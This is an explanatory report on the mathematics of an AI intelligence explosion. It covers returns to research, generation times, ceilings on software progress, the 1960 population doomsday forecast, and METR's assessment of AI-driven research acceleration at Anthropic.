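If the elasticity is 0.61, as in GATE, and AI and people start out doing equal amounts of work per task, an extra 1% of AI labour again adds 0.13% at first. Once AI labour has grown tenfold on the same tasks, it adds only 0.03%, and once it has grown 100-fold, less than 0.01%. The sum of the four terms falls in proportion, from 1 to about a quarter and then to less than a tenth. An economy that had just crossed the threshold would therefore soon drop back below it, unless AI kept taking over new tasks fast enough, the condition discussed in the previous section.

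The effect of an additional 1% of AI labour on research and output is therefore a better figure to compare with 13% than the share of tasks that AI does today. A company could measure this effect by varying the number of AI agents on its projects. If the effect held steady while the number of agents rose tenfold, the calibrated thresholds would be much more believable. If it fell by three quarters, the figures would look more like those for an elasticity of 0.61.

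### Forethought's judgements on three loops

Forethought looks at a later stage, when AI has taken over all the work in a loop. It gives what it calls rough estimates of the chance that progress accelerates if people don't deliberately slow it down.

| Loop | Chance that it accelerates alone | Chance together with the loops above it |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 50% | – |
| Chip technology | About 65% | About 75% |
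| Chip production | About 80% | About 90% |

Chip technology covers research and design at companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the machines that make them. Forethought starts from the same historical estimate of 5 and reduces it to 3 to account for the share of human thinking. It then doubles this to 6 because better chips also allow companies to train more capable models, and lowers it to about 4 because the easiest improvements come first. Some experts believe current chip technology is near its physical limits, so Forethought reduces the estimate again, without giving a figure, and concludes that it is still comfortably above 1.

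For the chip production loop to run without people, robots have to do the physical work. Forethought argues that doubling the number of robots could double the number they build, which already gives an r of 1, and that any improvement in their design would raise r. Scarce raw materials would lower it, but in the past innovation has more than made up for scarcity.

World population is a historical example of such a loop. More people grew more food and found better ways to farm, and the extra food supported more people. In Forethought's figures, population took 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. Growth has slowed since the 1960s even as the world has become much richer, because people with higher incomes have tended to have fewer children. This weakened the link from output to population even though food had not run out. The link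 from AI revenue to chips also depends on choices, since companies and investors could spend the money on something else.

Forethought combines the loops by adding their values of r and checking whether the total exceeds 1. This is the same as the calibrated model's condition when AI does all the work. The match is unsurprising, because Forethought's note draws on mathematical work by Halperin and Houlden, who developed the calibrated model with Davidson and Korinek.

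Forethought's combined probabilities, 75% for the first two loops and 90% for all three, are lower than they would be if the loops were independent. In that case, the chance that at least one loop accelerates on its own would be about 83% for the first two and about 97% for all three. Adding the values of r should raise these figures further, since two loops that are each too weak alone can succeed together. Forethought expects the loops to be strong or weak together, because extra intelligence that does little for research in one field may do little in the others too.

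Forethought's 65% estimate for chip technology also implies a 35% chance that r_H is below 1 even with AI doing all the work. The 13% threshold assumes that r_H is 5. If r_H were 0.8, AI would have to do about 30% of the work in every sector, and automating chip research alone could never be enough.

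## The time one round of improvement takes

Nearly every result so far comes from equations in which a gain speeds up research immediately. At a real company, staff and AI agents first have to test a new training method, train a model with it, check the model and deploy it. The generation time is the time between making an improvement and using it to work on the next one. Ord borrowed the term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions, and argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the generation time determines whether a blow-up is possible.

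### Rounds of fixed length

Suppose each round takes half a year and raises the software level from A to A + A². Starting from 1, the level grows as follows.

| Months | Software level | Average doubling time during the round, in months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – |
| 6 | 2 | 6 |
| 12 | 6 | 3.8 |
| 18 | 42 | 2.1 |
| 24 | 1,806 | 1.1 |
| 30 | 3,263,442 | 0.55 |

After five years the level is a number with 209 digits, but it is finite at every date, because only finitely many rounds fit in before then and each adds a finite amount. The same is true of a faster rule, such as adding e^A in each round. But the matching equation without rounds, dA/dt = A² with time in half-years, blows up after six months, when the stepwise version has only reached 2.

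The last column shows why doubling times can mislead. They shrink towards zero, as they would before a blow-up, but each round contains more doublings than the one before, so the total time still grows by half a year per round.

A smooth equation with a fixed delay behaves the same way. In dA/dt = f(A(t − T)), today's progress depends on the software level T years ago. For the first T years, it depends only on levels from before the start, which are finite, so A is still finite when those years end. The same argument applies to each later period of T years, so A is finite at every date.

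### Two conditions for a blow-up

A blow-up requires infinitely many rounds before a fixed date, so the rounds must get shorter quickly enough to fit. Ord's theorem requires both that the generation times add up to a finite total and that the gains in A add up without limit.

If the rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 years and so on, the first million take about 14 years, but the total time grows without limit as rounds are added. No rule of improvement can then produce a blow-up, not even one that multiplies A by 2^A each round. If the rounds instead take 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 years and so on, infinitely many fit into two years, and adding just 1 to A each round produces a blow-up.

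Ord gives a more extreme case, in which the nth round adds only 1/n to A and takes 1/n^1.01 years. All the rounds together take about 100.6 years. After 50 years A has gained only about 69, but it passes every finite value before year 101. The borderline for how fast the rounds must shorten is the same one that Osgood's criterion sets for continuous growth.

Ord illustrates the theorem with a simplified version of a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AIs do all the work of improving computers, and the first doubling of computing speed takes two years. The AIs then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after it half a year, and so on. These times add up to four years, even with infinitely many doublings.

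Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, modeled the feedback with two continuous equations instead of separate rounds. In the first, the research community grows in proportion to spending on AI researchers and to the computing power a dollar buys. In the second, computing power per dollar grows at a rate proportional to the size of the community, starting from a doubling every four years. If each year's spending could at first buy the equivalent of all human computer scientists, the blow-up comes after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21. Solomonoff took the infinity to mean that the equations stop being valid, and expected a research community at least 100 times as large by the 11-year mark.

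The weak point of the four-year version is its assumption that every part of a round speeds up. Suppose each doubling also needs three months of manufacturing that never get shorter. The rounds then take 2.25, 1.25, 0.75 and 0.5 years, and later ones approach three months. By the end of year four, when the original version blows up, this one has completed only two doublings. By year ten it has completed 24, a more than 16-million-fold improvement, and it continues at about four doublings a year.

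Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, later found that the total time for all rounds can be finite even if speed doesn't double each round. The total is finite if the computers of the nth generation are n² times as fast as the first, but it grows without limit if they are only n times as fast.

### How long the rounds are now

Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for later training on tasks with checkable answers. Outsiders currently have to rely on estimates for parts of each loop.

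The shortest loops improve the software around a model, such as the instructions and tools that turn it into an agent. A model can rewrite these in seconds. Ord expects such loops to run out of improvements soon if the model itself stays the same. Davidson and colleagues say in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* that adjusting an existing model with further training takes much less time than training a new one.

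Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), another research note by Tom Davidson, puts the training run for a new model at about three months and the gap between releases of leading models at one to two years. The training run is shorter than the generation time because research has to come before it, and the gap between releases can be longer because a company can use a new model for research before releasing it to customers.

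Hardware loops take longer. Davidson and colleagues note that factories can start making a new chip design within weeks, but they estimated in 2025 that factories would need about a year to make as many chips as already existed. The chips also need buildings and power. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* reports that the Colossus data centre took 122 days to build, but that one to two years is more typical. Ord estimates that a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades.

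### Can AI shorten its own training?

A company can use a more efficient training method to get a better model with the same computing power, or an equally good model with less. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that AI systems could use the second option to keep shortening their own training. Cunningham and colleagues report a 700-fold fall in the time needed to match GPT-2, which shows how far training time can fall when the target stays fixed. Companies have mostly used such gains to train better models.

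Forethought's note calculates how much the need to shorten training delays the blow-up. In Davidson's central estimate, without retraining, the software level has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. Each doubling of the software level then takes 87% as long as the one before, and infinitely many take about 7.7 times as long as the first. To halve the training time as well, the company has to use the gain from one further doubling to speed up training. With six doublings instead of five, each takes 89% as long as the last, and the total rises to about 9.2 times the first. Retraining thus delays the blow-up by about 20%. If one doubling were enough to double the pace without retraining, retraining would raise the number to two and make the total about 70% longer.

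This calculation assumes that companies shorten their training runs gradually as research speeds up. Davidson also modelled a sudden start, in which AI takes over all the research while training runs are still long and software is already doubling about once a month. The next table shows how many months pass before the model blows up.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
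|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Forethought concludes from these results that an explosion in under ten months is unlikely unless training runs get shorter beforehand or companies find large improvements that need no retraining.

The model still blows up because it has no minimum wait. Half the chips train the AI continuously, and all training makes it more productive immediately. If a new AI had to finish a training run of some minimum length before it could help, Ord's theorem would rule out the blow-up, although the first few months might look much the same. Part of the slowdown comes from leaving only half the chips for research.

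There is probably a minimum time that one round of improvement takes. Using twice as many chips halves the time of a training run only if the work can be divided between them. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that some calculations in training have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more runs at the same time, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each sequence of calculations. Ord also considers it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero.

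### When the rounds stop getting shorter

Ord describes an explosion in four phases:

1. People do the research, and progress is exponential at human speed.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter, so the growth rate rises.
3. The generation time reaches its minimum, and progress is exponential again, now at machine speed.
4. Progress slows as the AI systems approach a ceiling, whose height is a separate question.

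For example, suppose every round doubles the software level. The first round takes 12 months, and each later one is 20% shorter until the rounds reach a minimum of one month, which happens after 12 rounds and about 56 months. The software level then rises 16-fold in the next four months and about 4,000-fold every year. Without the minimum, progress would be identical up to month 56 but would blow up in month 60. An observer in month 50 could not tell the two cases apart from the record of progress, but might know how much of each round was waiting time that no one could remove.

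The third phase depends on each round improving the software by the same proportion, an assumption Ord calls plausible. In Jones's equation, this is true only if the returns to research, r, are exactly 1. If r is above 1, each round brings a larger percentage gain than the last, so growth keeps accelerating even at the minimum generation time, as in the example with A + A². If r is below 1, the percentage gain shrinks with each round, so software can't keep growing exponentially at machine speed on a fixed stock of chips.

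Trammell's limit on how many researchers a project can use at once, mentioned in the section on returns to research, could keep growth close to exponential even if r is above 1. Better ways to divide and combine the work raise the limit, and Trammell gives Anthropic's teams of agents as an example. If the limit rises as fast as the supply of researchers, the usual models hold. If it rises more slowly but still faster than the technology, an explosion takes longer. If it rises just fast enough for exponential growth, automation raises the growth rate but doesn't make it climb indefinitely. Researchers have hardly begun to measure which case applies.

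### A reproduction number for AI research

Epidemiologists use two numbers to describe how an infection spreads. The reproduction number is how many people each patient infects, and the generation time is how long this takes. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds a model of AI research on the same lines. Burtsev measures capability by how cheaply AI can do a fixed set of tasks, and defines

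R = χa/σ

A 1% improvement in AI would raise the productivity of later research by a% if none of the benefit were lost in testing, integration and training. χ is the share of the benefit that remains after those steps. The same improvement also lowers research productivity by σ%, because the remaining problems are harder. A small extra gain leads to a larger one in the next round if R is above 1, but its effects die away if R is below 1.

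When AI does all the research in Jones's model, χa equals λ and σ equals β, so R is the same ratio as r. Keeping χ separate shows how a company could have very capable AI researchers and a weak feedback loop. For instance, if reviewers can check only a third of the agents' proposals, most of the potential gain never reaches the next model.

Suppose a company gets slightly ahead of the path it was on. If R is above 1, its lead grows, but the delay, τ, limits how fast. Measured on a logarithmic scale, the lead can grow by at most a factor of R per delay, however many chips or staff the company adds. With R at 2 and a delay of half a year, a 10% lead can grow to at most 21% in half a year and 46% in a year. With R at 1.2 and the same delay, the lead takes at least 1.9 years to double. Shortening the delay raises this limit but doesn't change whether R is above 1.

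Burtsev then simulated several strengths of feedback, always with a half-year delay and a fixed ceiling. In the model, AI is human-level halfway to the ceiling and superintelligent at 80%. Without feedback, the simulated AI reaches human level after 24 years, a figure Burtsev took from surveys of experts.

| Recursive gain (a) | Years to human level | Years to superintelligence | Years between them |
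|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

In the second row, superintelligence arrives 22 years earlier than without feedback, even though R never reaches 1. In the last row, the step from human level to superintelligence takes less than the half year that improvements need to affect research. Superintelligence therefore arrives before any human-level system has contributed to the research, and systems below human level have done all the work.

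No data support choosing a = 15 over a = 0.5, and Burtsev presents the dates as consequences of the chosen numbers, not as forecasts. But the simulations show that a transition can be very abrupt even with a fixed delay.

Improvements can also travel between companies. Burtsev represents these links as a matrix, and the network amplifies gains if the matrix's spectral radius is above 1, even if every company would be below 1 alone. In one simulation, three such companies share results freely with a half-year delay and go from human level to superintelligence in 2.8 years. In another, rival blocs put in 50% more research effort but share less and take a year to absorb one another's advances. They reach human level nine months sooner but then take 4.5 years to reach superintelligence. The links also differ in strength between the two simulations, so the longer delay can't explain the whole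 difference.

### How much protection a delay gives

Progress can still be too fast to manage even if a blow-up is ruled out. Ord notes that if automation made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, a decade of progress would arrive every year. In the first example of this section, a government that took a year to respond to a software level of 42 would by then face a level of more than three million.

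Long rounds can even make it harder to respond. A 16-fold improvement in a year could come as four new models, each twice as good as the last, or as one model that is 16 times as good. In the second case, there are no intermediate models to learn from. Ord lists this loss of warning among the dangers of recursive self-improvement.

The generation time still affects forecasts well before any blow-up. In GovAI's calculation from the section on returns to research, the first doubling of the software level takes 4.5 months, and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before. The third doubling takes 2.6 months, less than a three-month training run, and the tenth takes under 12 days. To keep to that schedule, a company would need much shorter runs, several doublings from each new model, or a steady supply of improvements that work without retraining. Better prompting, better use of tools and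 more efficient ways to run a finished model all work without retraining, but there is no evidence that they could produce repeated doublings on their own.

In Davidson's middle case, a first run of 100 days lengthens the explosion from 5 months to 16. Eleven more months could be enough for a company to finish safety tests or for a government to pass an emergency rule, though hardly for an international treaty. Governments could also make the rounds longer by requiring a fixed period of testing before a new model may work on its successor. This would set a legal minimum on that loop's generation time but would not limit how much each round achieves, so a government that wanted to control the pace would also need to limit the size of each step.

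## Ceilings and the end of accelerating growth

Unlike a minimum generation time, which only rules out a blow-up, a ceiling limits how good software can eventually become. No real quantity can become infinite, so any process that follows a blow-up curve must leave it at some point, and how far it gets first is what matters in practice. Genewein and colleagues write that growth in finite natural systems typically slows well before the singularity and follows an S-shaped curve, but that nobody knows where this slowing would begin for automated AI research.

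### Hyperbolic growth with a ceiling

The braking term of the logistic equation can also go into the power law:

dA/dt = kA^p(1 − A/K)

Here K is the ceiling. Dividing by A gives the growth rate, kA^(p − 1)(1 − A/K). When A rises by 1%, the first part of this expression rises by (p − 1)%, and the bracket falls by A/(K − A)%. The growth rate peaks where the two effects cancel, which is at

A = (1 − 1/p)K

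With a growth exponent of 1.2, acceleration therefore ends at one sixth of the ceiling. With an exponent of 1, the formula gives zero, because the growth rate of a plain logistic curve falls from the start. The next table also gives the peak growth rate, as a multiple of the starting rate, for two ceilings.

| Growth exponent | Growth rate peaks at | Peak rate if the ceiling is 1,000 times the starting level | Peak rate if it is 1,000,000 times |
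|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% of the ceiling | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 1.2 | 17% | 2.3 | 9.2 |
| 1.5 | 33% | 12 | 385 |
| 2 | 50% | 250 | 250,000 |

At one sixth of the ceiling, only 2.6 doublings remain. Suppose A starts at 1, initially grows at 50% a year with an exponent of 1.2, and has a ceiling of a million. Without the ceiling, it would blow up after ten years. After nine years, the ceiling has lowered A by only 11%. The growth rate peaks about seven weeks later, at 460% a year, when A reaches one sixth of the ceiling. A passes 90% of the ceiling before the ten years are over.

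This equation assumes the ceiling has almost no effect until A is close to it. When A is a thousandth of the ceiling, the bracket slows growth by only 0.1%. If good ideas become scarce much earlier, acceleration ends much earlier.

### A simulation in which returns keep falling

Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes a slowing effect from the start. In the simulation, a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, a 900-fold increase in research labour. Its stock of chips stays fixed, and nobody pauses the work for safety checks or legal review.

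Davidson and Houlden assume that software progress first jumps to between 2 and 32 times its recent pace, with a median of 8. Five AI researchers guessed, on average, that AI progress as a whole would become 5 times as fast, which corresponds to 10 times for software alone if software accounts for half of all progress. The same researchers' estimates of separate sources of speed-up gave 28 times for software, and a simple production function gave 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a median below all three figures because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements.

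After the jump, the returns to research, r, determine whether the pace keeps rising. Davidson and Houlden's range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Their r already allows for labour being only one of two inputs, so the threshold is 1. They reached the median in six steps:

1. They started from an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision.
2. They doubled it to 2.8, because better training also makes the AI researchers more capable.
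3. They raised it to 4 to include improvements made after pretraining.
4. They lowered it to 3, because computing power for experiments would stop growing.
5. They lowered it to 1.7, because researchers would no longer get ever larger hardware on which to find new methods.
6. They lowered it to 1.2, because returns should get worse as software approaches its limits.

Every adjustment is larger than the gap between 1.2 and the threshold. The fourth adjustment is also fairly small, because Davidson and Houlden argue that the number of experiments near the size of the leading models had not been growing anyway. If experiments had instead grown as fast as the workforce, the labour share of one half in their model would have cut the 4 to 2, and the final figure would be about 0.8.

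In the simulation, r falls by the same amount with every doubling of the software level and reaches zero at the limit. Starting from 1.2, it drops to 1 after one sixth of the doublings needed to reach the limit. If the limit is 11 factors of ten above the starting level, the middle of the simulation's range, acceleration ends after less than two factors of ten, with software still more than a billion-fold below the limit. With the (1 − A/K) brake and the same starting exponent, 1.05, growth would accelerate until software was only 21-fold below the limit.

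With every input at its median and no limit, the equation would blow up after about 11 months. With the falling r, the pace peaks within about five months at less than 11 times the old pace, and most of that increase comes from the initial jump to 8 times. Davidson and Houlden say their assumption about r could be very wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse early because further gains need enormous experiments, or they might hold up until software is within a factor of ten of the limit.

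### How far away are the limits of software?

Davidson and Houlden estimated the distance to the ceiling by first comparing AI training with human learning. If a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, it does about 10^24 in 30 years of learning. They assume that training the first AI able to automate all the research takes about 10^28 operations, so it learns 10,000 times less efficiently than a person, with a range of 100 to 1 million times. They then listed ways a system could learn more efficiently than people do.

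| Possible improvement on human learning | Estimated gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Far more data for a brain of the same size | 10–100,000 times |
| More time on relevant material | 3–10 times |
| Better material | 3–300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3–100 times |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3–10 times |
| Fundamentally better learning algorithms | 3–30 times |
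| Better coordination between copies | 3–10 times |

The low figures multiply to about four factors of ten and the high ones to about 14. Davidson and Houlden reduced the 14 to 10 because it seemed extremely high and some of the gains might overlap. Adding the gap of two to six factors of ten between AI and human learning brings the total to 6 to 16. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they treat this as room for 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace.

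The first row has the firmest basis. The Chinchilla rule is to train a language model on about 20 pieces of data per parameter. A brain has about 10^14 connections but takes in about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, if each second counts as one. Applying the rule to the brain gives a possible gain of 4.5 orders of magnitude, though the rule was derived from language models and may not hold for brains.

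For comparison, the 700-fold improvement on the GPT-2 measure is just under three factors of ten. But that is a reduction in the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of ability, whereas Davidson and Houlden ask how much ability a fixed amount of computing power can produce. They expect much more room for improvement in the latter.

### How many years of progress fit into one

The next table gives the main results. As a simple check, its last column shows the chance that the initial jump alone would be enough if the pace then stayed constant and no limit took effect.

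| Progress at the recent pace | Simulation | Initial jump alone |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years within one year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years within one year | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years within four months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years within four months | 12% | 0% |

In the model, software accounts for half of past progress and the chips are fixed, so fitting three years of progress into one requires software to improve six times as fast as before. The assumed range for the initial jump already gives a 60% chance of that. The one-year results depend mostly on this range, so we can learn little about the feedback from them. The close match for ten years of progress is partly luck. In 40% of the runs, the limit is less than ten years of progress away, so that much progress is impossible, but acceleration in other runs offsets this. Feedback matters much more over four months,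 where it doubles the chance of three years of progress.

The chance of ten years' progress in one year rises to 32% in a variant where AI takes over the research gradually over five years, with higher returns and more distant limits. Davidson and Houlden think 30 years' progress in one year would require either an efficiency gain of 30 orders of magnitude or a fundamentally new kind of AI.

### Guessed inputs in a formal model

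In the LessWrong discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, one commenter objected that the model looked far more rigorous than its inputs justified. The commenter asked why fundamentally better algorithms should bring a gain of 3 to 30 times rather than 300 or 3 million, and saw no argument in the paper that ruled out the larger numbers. The commenter also said that casual readers would take the formal presentation as evidence for the forecast.

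Davidson replied that the model is four lines of code and the paper is long because it estimates each input from several angles. Writing the model down lets other people see what the assumptions imply and substitute their own. But he agreed that the figure for better algorithms was especially ungrounded and that the true uncertainty about the limit was much wider, which would assign more probability to very dramatic explosions. He removed the word "exactly" from the paper's description of its aim and added warnings about guesswork.

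He also reran the model with a ceiling of up to 16 orders of magnitude above human learning, instead of 10. The chance of ten years' progress in one year rose by about ten percentage points, while the chance of three years' progress hardly changed.

The critic is right about the limit, which has the least evidence behind it. The rerun suggests that this weakness matters little for the more modest result, which depends instead on the initial jump. But the evidence for the jump is largely guesses by a handful of researchers, so the same objection applies there.

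### Efficiency, data and answers that no one can check

A company at the limit of efficiency could still make progress by buying more chips, but other ceilings would be harder to overcome that way.

One ceiling is the information in the available data. Suppose a drug raises the recovery rate from 50% to 51%. A trial needs about 40,000 patients in each group to detect this reliably, and reasoning about a trial of 1,000 cannot make up for the missing patients. Better algorithms extract more from the same data, but only until they have extracted all the information it contains. Genewein and colleagues think AI systems may get past a shortage of high-quality training data by generating their own, in simulations and in the real world. This is easiest in games or mathematics, where generating data requires only computing power, and slowest where the data come from patients or factories.

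Davidson named the treatment of data as one of the biggest weaknesses of the model and of most thinking about an intelligence explosion. Automated researchers probably won't find another source of data as convenient as the internet. They might compensate by writing training material aimed at the skills that most need improving. The model counts data as part of software, so it assumes this substitute works well enough to continue the past trend.

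AI's ability at tasks whose answers a computer can't check, such as choosing a research direction, could also level off while efficiency keeps rising. This would hold back the feedback loop only if AI research needs that ability, so a ceiling on writing novels wouldn't matter. If the ceiling were on choosing experiments, people would still have to do some research tasks, and the capability condition for acceleration would eventually fail.

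### The forecast of an infinite population

World population followed a blow-up curve closely enough for scientists to put a date on the infinity. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They reasoned that people, unlike most species, can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might grow faster. Hart (2026), in *News just in*, contrasts people with bacteria, which only double at a steady pace even in ideal conditions. The best fit was

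population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The growth exponent is 2.01, so growth is almost exactly hyperbolic, and each doubling takes about half the time left before the formula becomes infinite. That happens on 13 November 2026, von Foerster's birthday. The typical error was about 7%. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen calls the exact day a joke and points out that the fit had a margin of 5.5 years either way.

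The next table compares the formula with the United Nations' dates for when world population passed each billion. The last figure comes from TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026).

| Date | Actual population | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3 billion | 2.8 billion |
| 1974 | 4 billion | 3.6 billion |
| 1987 | 5 billion | 4.7 billion |
| 1999 | 6 billion | 6.8 billion |
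| 2011 | 7 billion | 12 billion |
| 2022 | 8 billion | 45 billion |
| 13 November 2026 | About 8.3 billion | Infinite |

For more than 30 years, the real population was ahead of the forecast. A 1987 follow-up in *Science*, listed on the website of the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby, had the title "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". It was still ahead in 1994, about halfway to the date, according to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*

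The failure was visible much earlier in the growth rate, which peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and had fallen to about 1.8% by 1980, when the formula required 2.1%. This may explain why accounts differ on when the formula failed. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) places the growing divergence in the late 1970s, while *End of the world in 2026?*, which compares population levels, puts it at around 2000.

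The fit was also less informative than 2,000 years of data suggest. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), the physicist Victor Yakovenko found hyperbolic growth only from about 1700 to 2000, with an extrapolated blow-up in 2030. Population was 0.58 billion at the start of that period and about 3.5 billion when the growth rate peaked, so it doubled fewer than three times while growth was accelerating. *End of the world in 2026?* adds that a blow-up around 2100 also fits reasonably well with a slightly different exponent. The 5.5-year margin accounted for errors in the data but not for the chance that the formula would stop applying.

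Population growth stopped accelerating because richer families chose to have fewer children, as the section on linked loops described, and not because people starved. Von Foerster and his colleagues had predicted that starvation would not end the acceleration, joking that people's great-great-grandchildren would instead "be squeezed to death".

A fixed ceiling describes the slowdown in population growth badly. With an exponent of 2, the growth rate peaks at half the ceiling, which would put the ceiling at about 7 billion, and the population passed that in 2011. *Verhulst correction to Doomsday model* adds a ceiling to the 1960 equation and gets a reasonable-looking curve, but it uses data that already include the slowdown. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, argues that von Foerster never believed in the date and expected some form of social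 or natural control to intervene. The 1960 paper discussed reducing the average number of children per family to just above two.

### What the population forecast means for AI

The population forecast is strong evidence that growth can closely fit a hyperbola for centuries without ending in a blow-up. It is only weak evidence about how far an AI feedback loop would run, because population growth depended on parents' choices, whereas a company that can copy an AI researcher has a commercial reason to make more copies whenever it can afford the chips and electricity. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, suggests that AI could restart the old loop between people and technology by turning money into researchers.

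But the AI feedback loop depends on choices too. Investors, managers or governments could weaken it while software was still far from its technical limits, and estimating those limits would not help predict this. Population's growth rate fell below the formula's prediction about 15 years before population itself did, so a slowdown in AI would probably appear first as doubling times that stop getting shorter, while software still looked above its projected level.

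## Telling a one-time speed-up from self-sustaining acceleration

AI already speeds up research at the leading AI companies, but that alone does not show that the returns to research, r, are above 1. A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still give research a large one-time boost.

Suppose a company gives its researchers a new coding agent, and the company's software starts to improve twice as fast. This doubles the constant k in the equation dA/dt = kA^p. Each later doubling of the software level multiplies the growth rate by 2^(p − 1), which is 1.15 for a growth exponent p of 1.2 and 0.87 for an exponent of 0.8. The next table assumes that software was growing at 100% a year (continuously compounded) before the agent arrived and that the company adds no chips or staff afterwards. The table gives the pace as a multiple of the original growth rate.

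| Doublings since the speed-up | Pace at p = 1.2 | Months taken | Pace at p = 0.8 | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 7.3 | 1.5 | 9.6 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 10.2 | 1.3 | 15.5 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 12.8 | 1.15 | 22.2 |

After four doublings, the pace is 3.5 times the original in the first case but only 1.15 times in the second, where most of the speed-up has gone. The first doubling takes about four months in both cases, though, so with ordinary measurement error nobody could tell them apart at that point.

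Real companies keep adding chips and staff. Even a loop with r at 0.7 can accelerate for years if its hardware grows steadily, as described in the section on returns to research. Several years of rising growth rates would therefore not prove that r is above 1 unless researchers could subtract the effect of the new chips.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence about a single company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's summary of the assessment, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), says the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from August to October. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably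 improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a speed-up closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

The public part of the evidence is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. On Epoch AI's own scale, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored about 159 in March 2026. If each point represents roughly the same percentage gain in effective compute, a straight line on the index over time means that effective compute is growing exponentially, and doubling the line's slope doubles the growth rate.

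On Anthropic's version of the index, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the same scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this gap may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

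METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025, when the acceleration began. AI systems could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers told METR of "signs of life". Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

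Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks, which an outsider would most need to estimate r. Readers therefore have to decide how far to trust the 80%, which is a judgement by people who saw good data.

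We also can't answer the question about r from the published graph, because it compares one average slope with another. After a one-time speed-up in October 2025, the line would be steeper but straight, whereas with self-sustaining acceleration it would keep getting steeper. There are too few models since October 2025 to reveal a gradual bend.

A one-time jump could also look like a steeper line. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, acknowledges that the public models alone would fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, with the same slope before and after. The unreleased models in METR's data rule that out. A pseudonymous commenter, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph with both a jump and a change of slope, and found a good fit with the later slope 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one. So part of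 the 1.9 may come from one larger family of models, but probably not all of it.

### More chips, more staff or a late start

Growth in chips and staff can explain a speed-up only if that growth itself got faster, because the old pace already reflected steady growth. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Faster growth in Anthropic's staff also seems an unlikely cause. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, treats the human workforce as growing at about its old rate.

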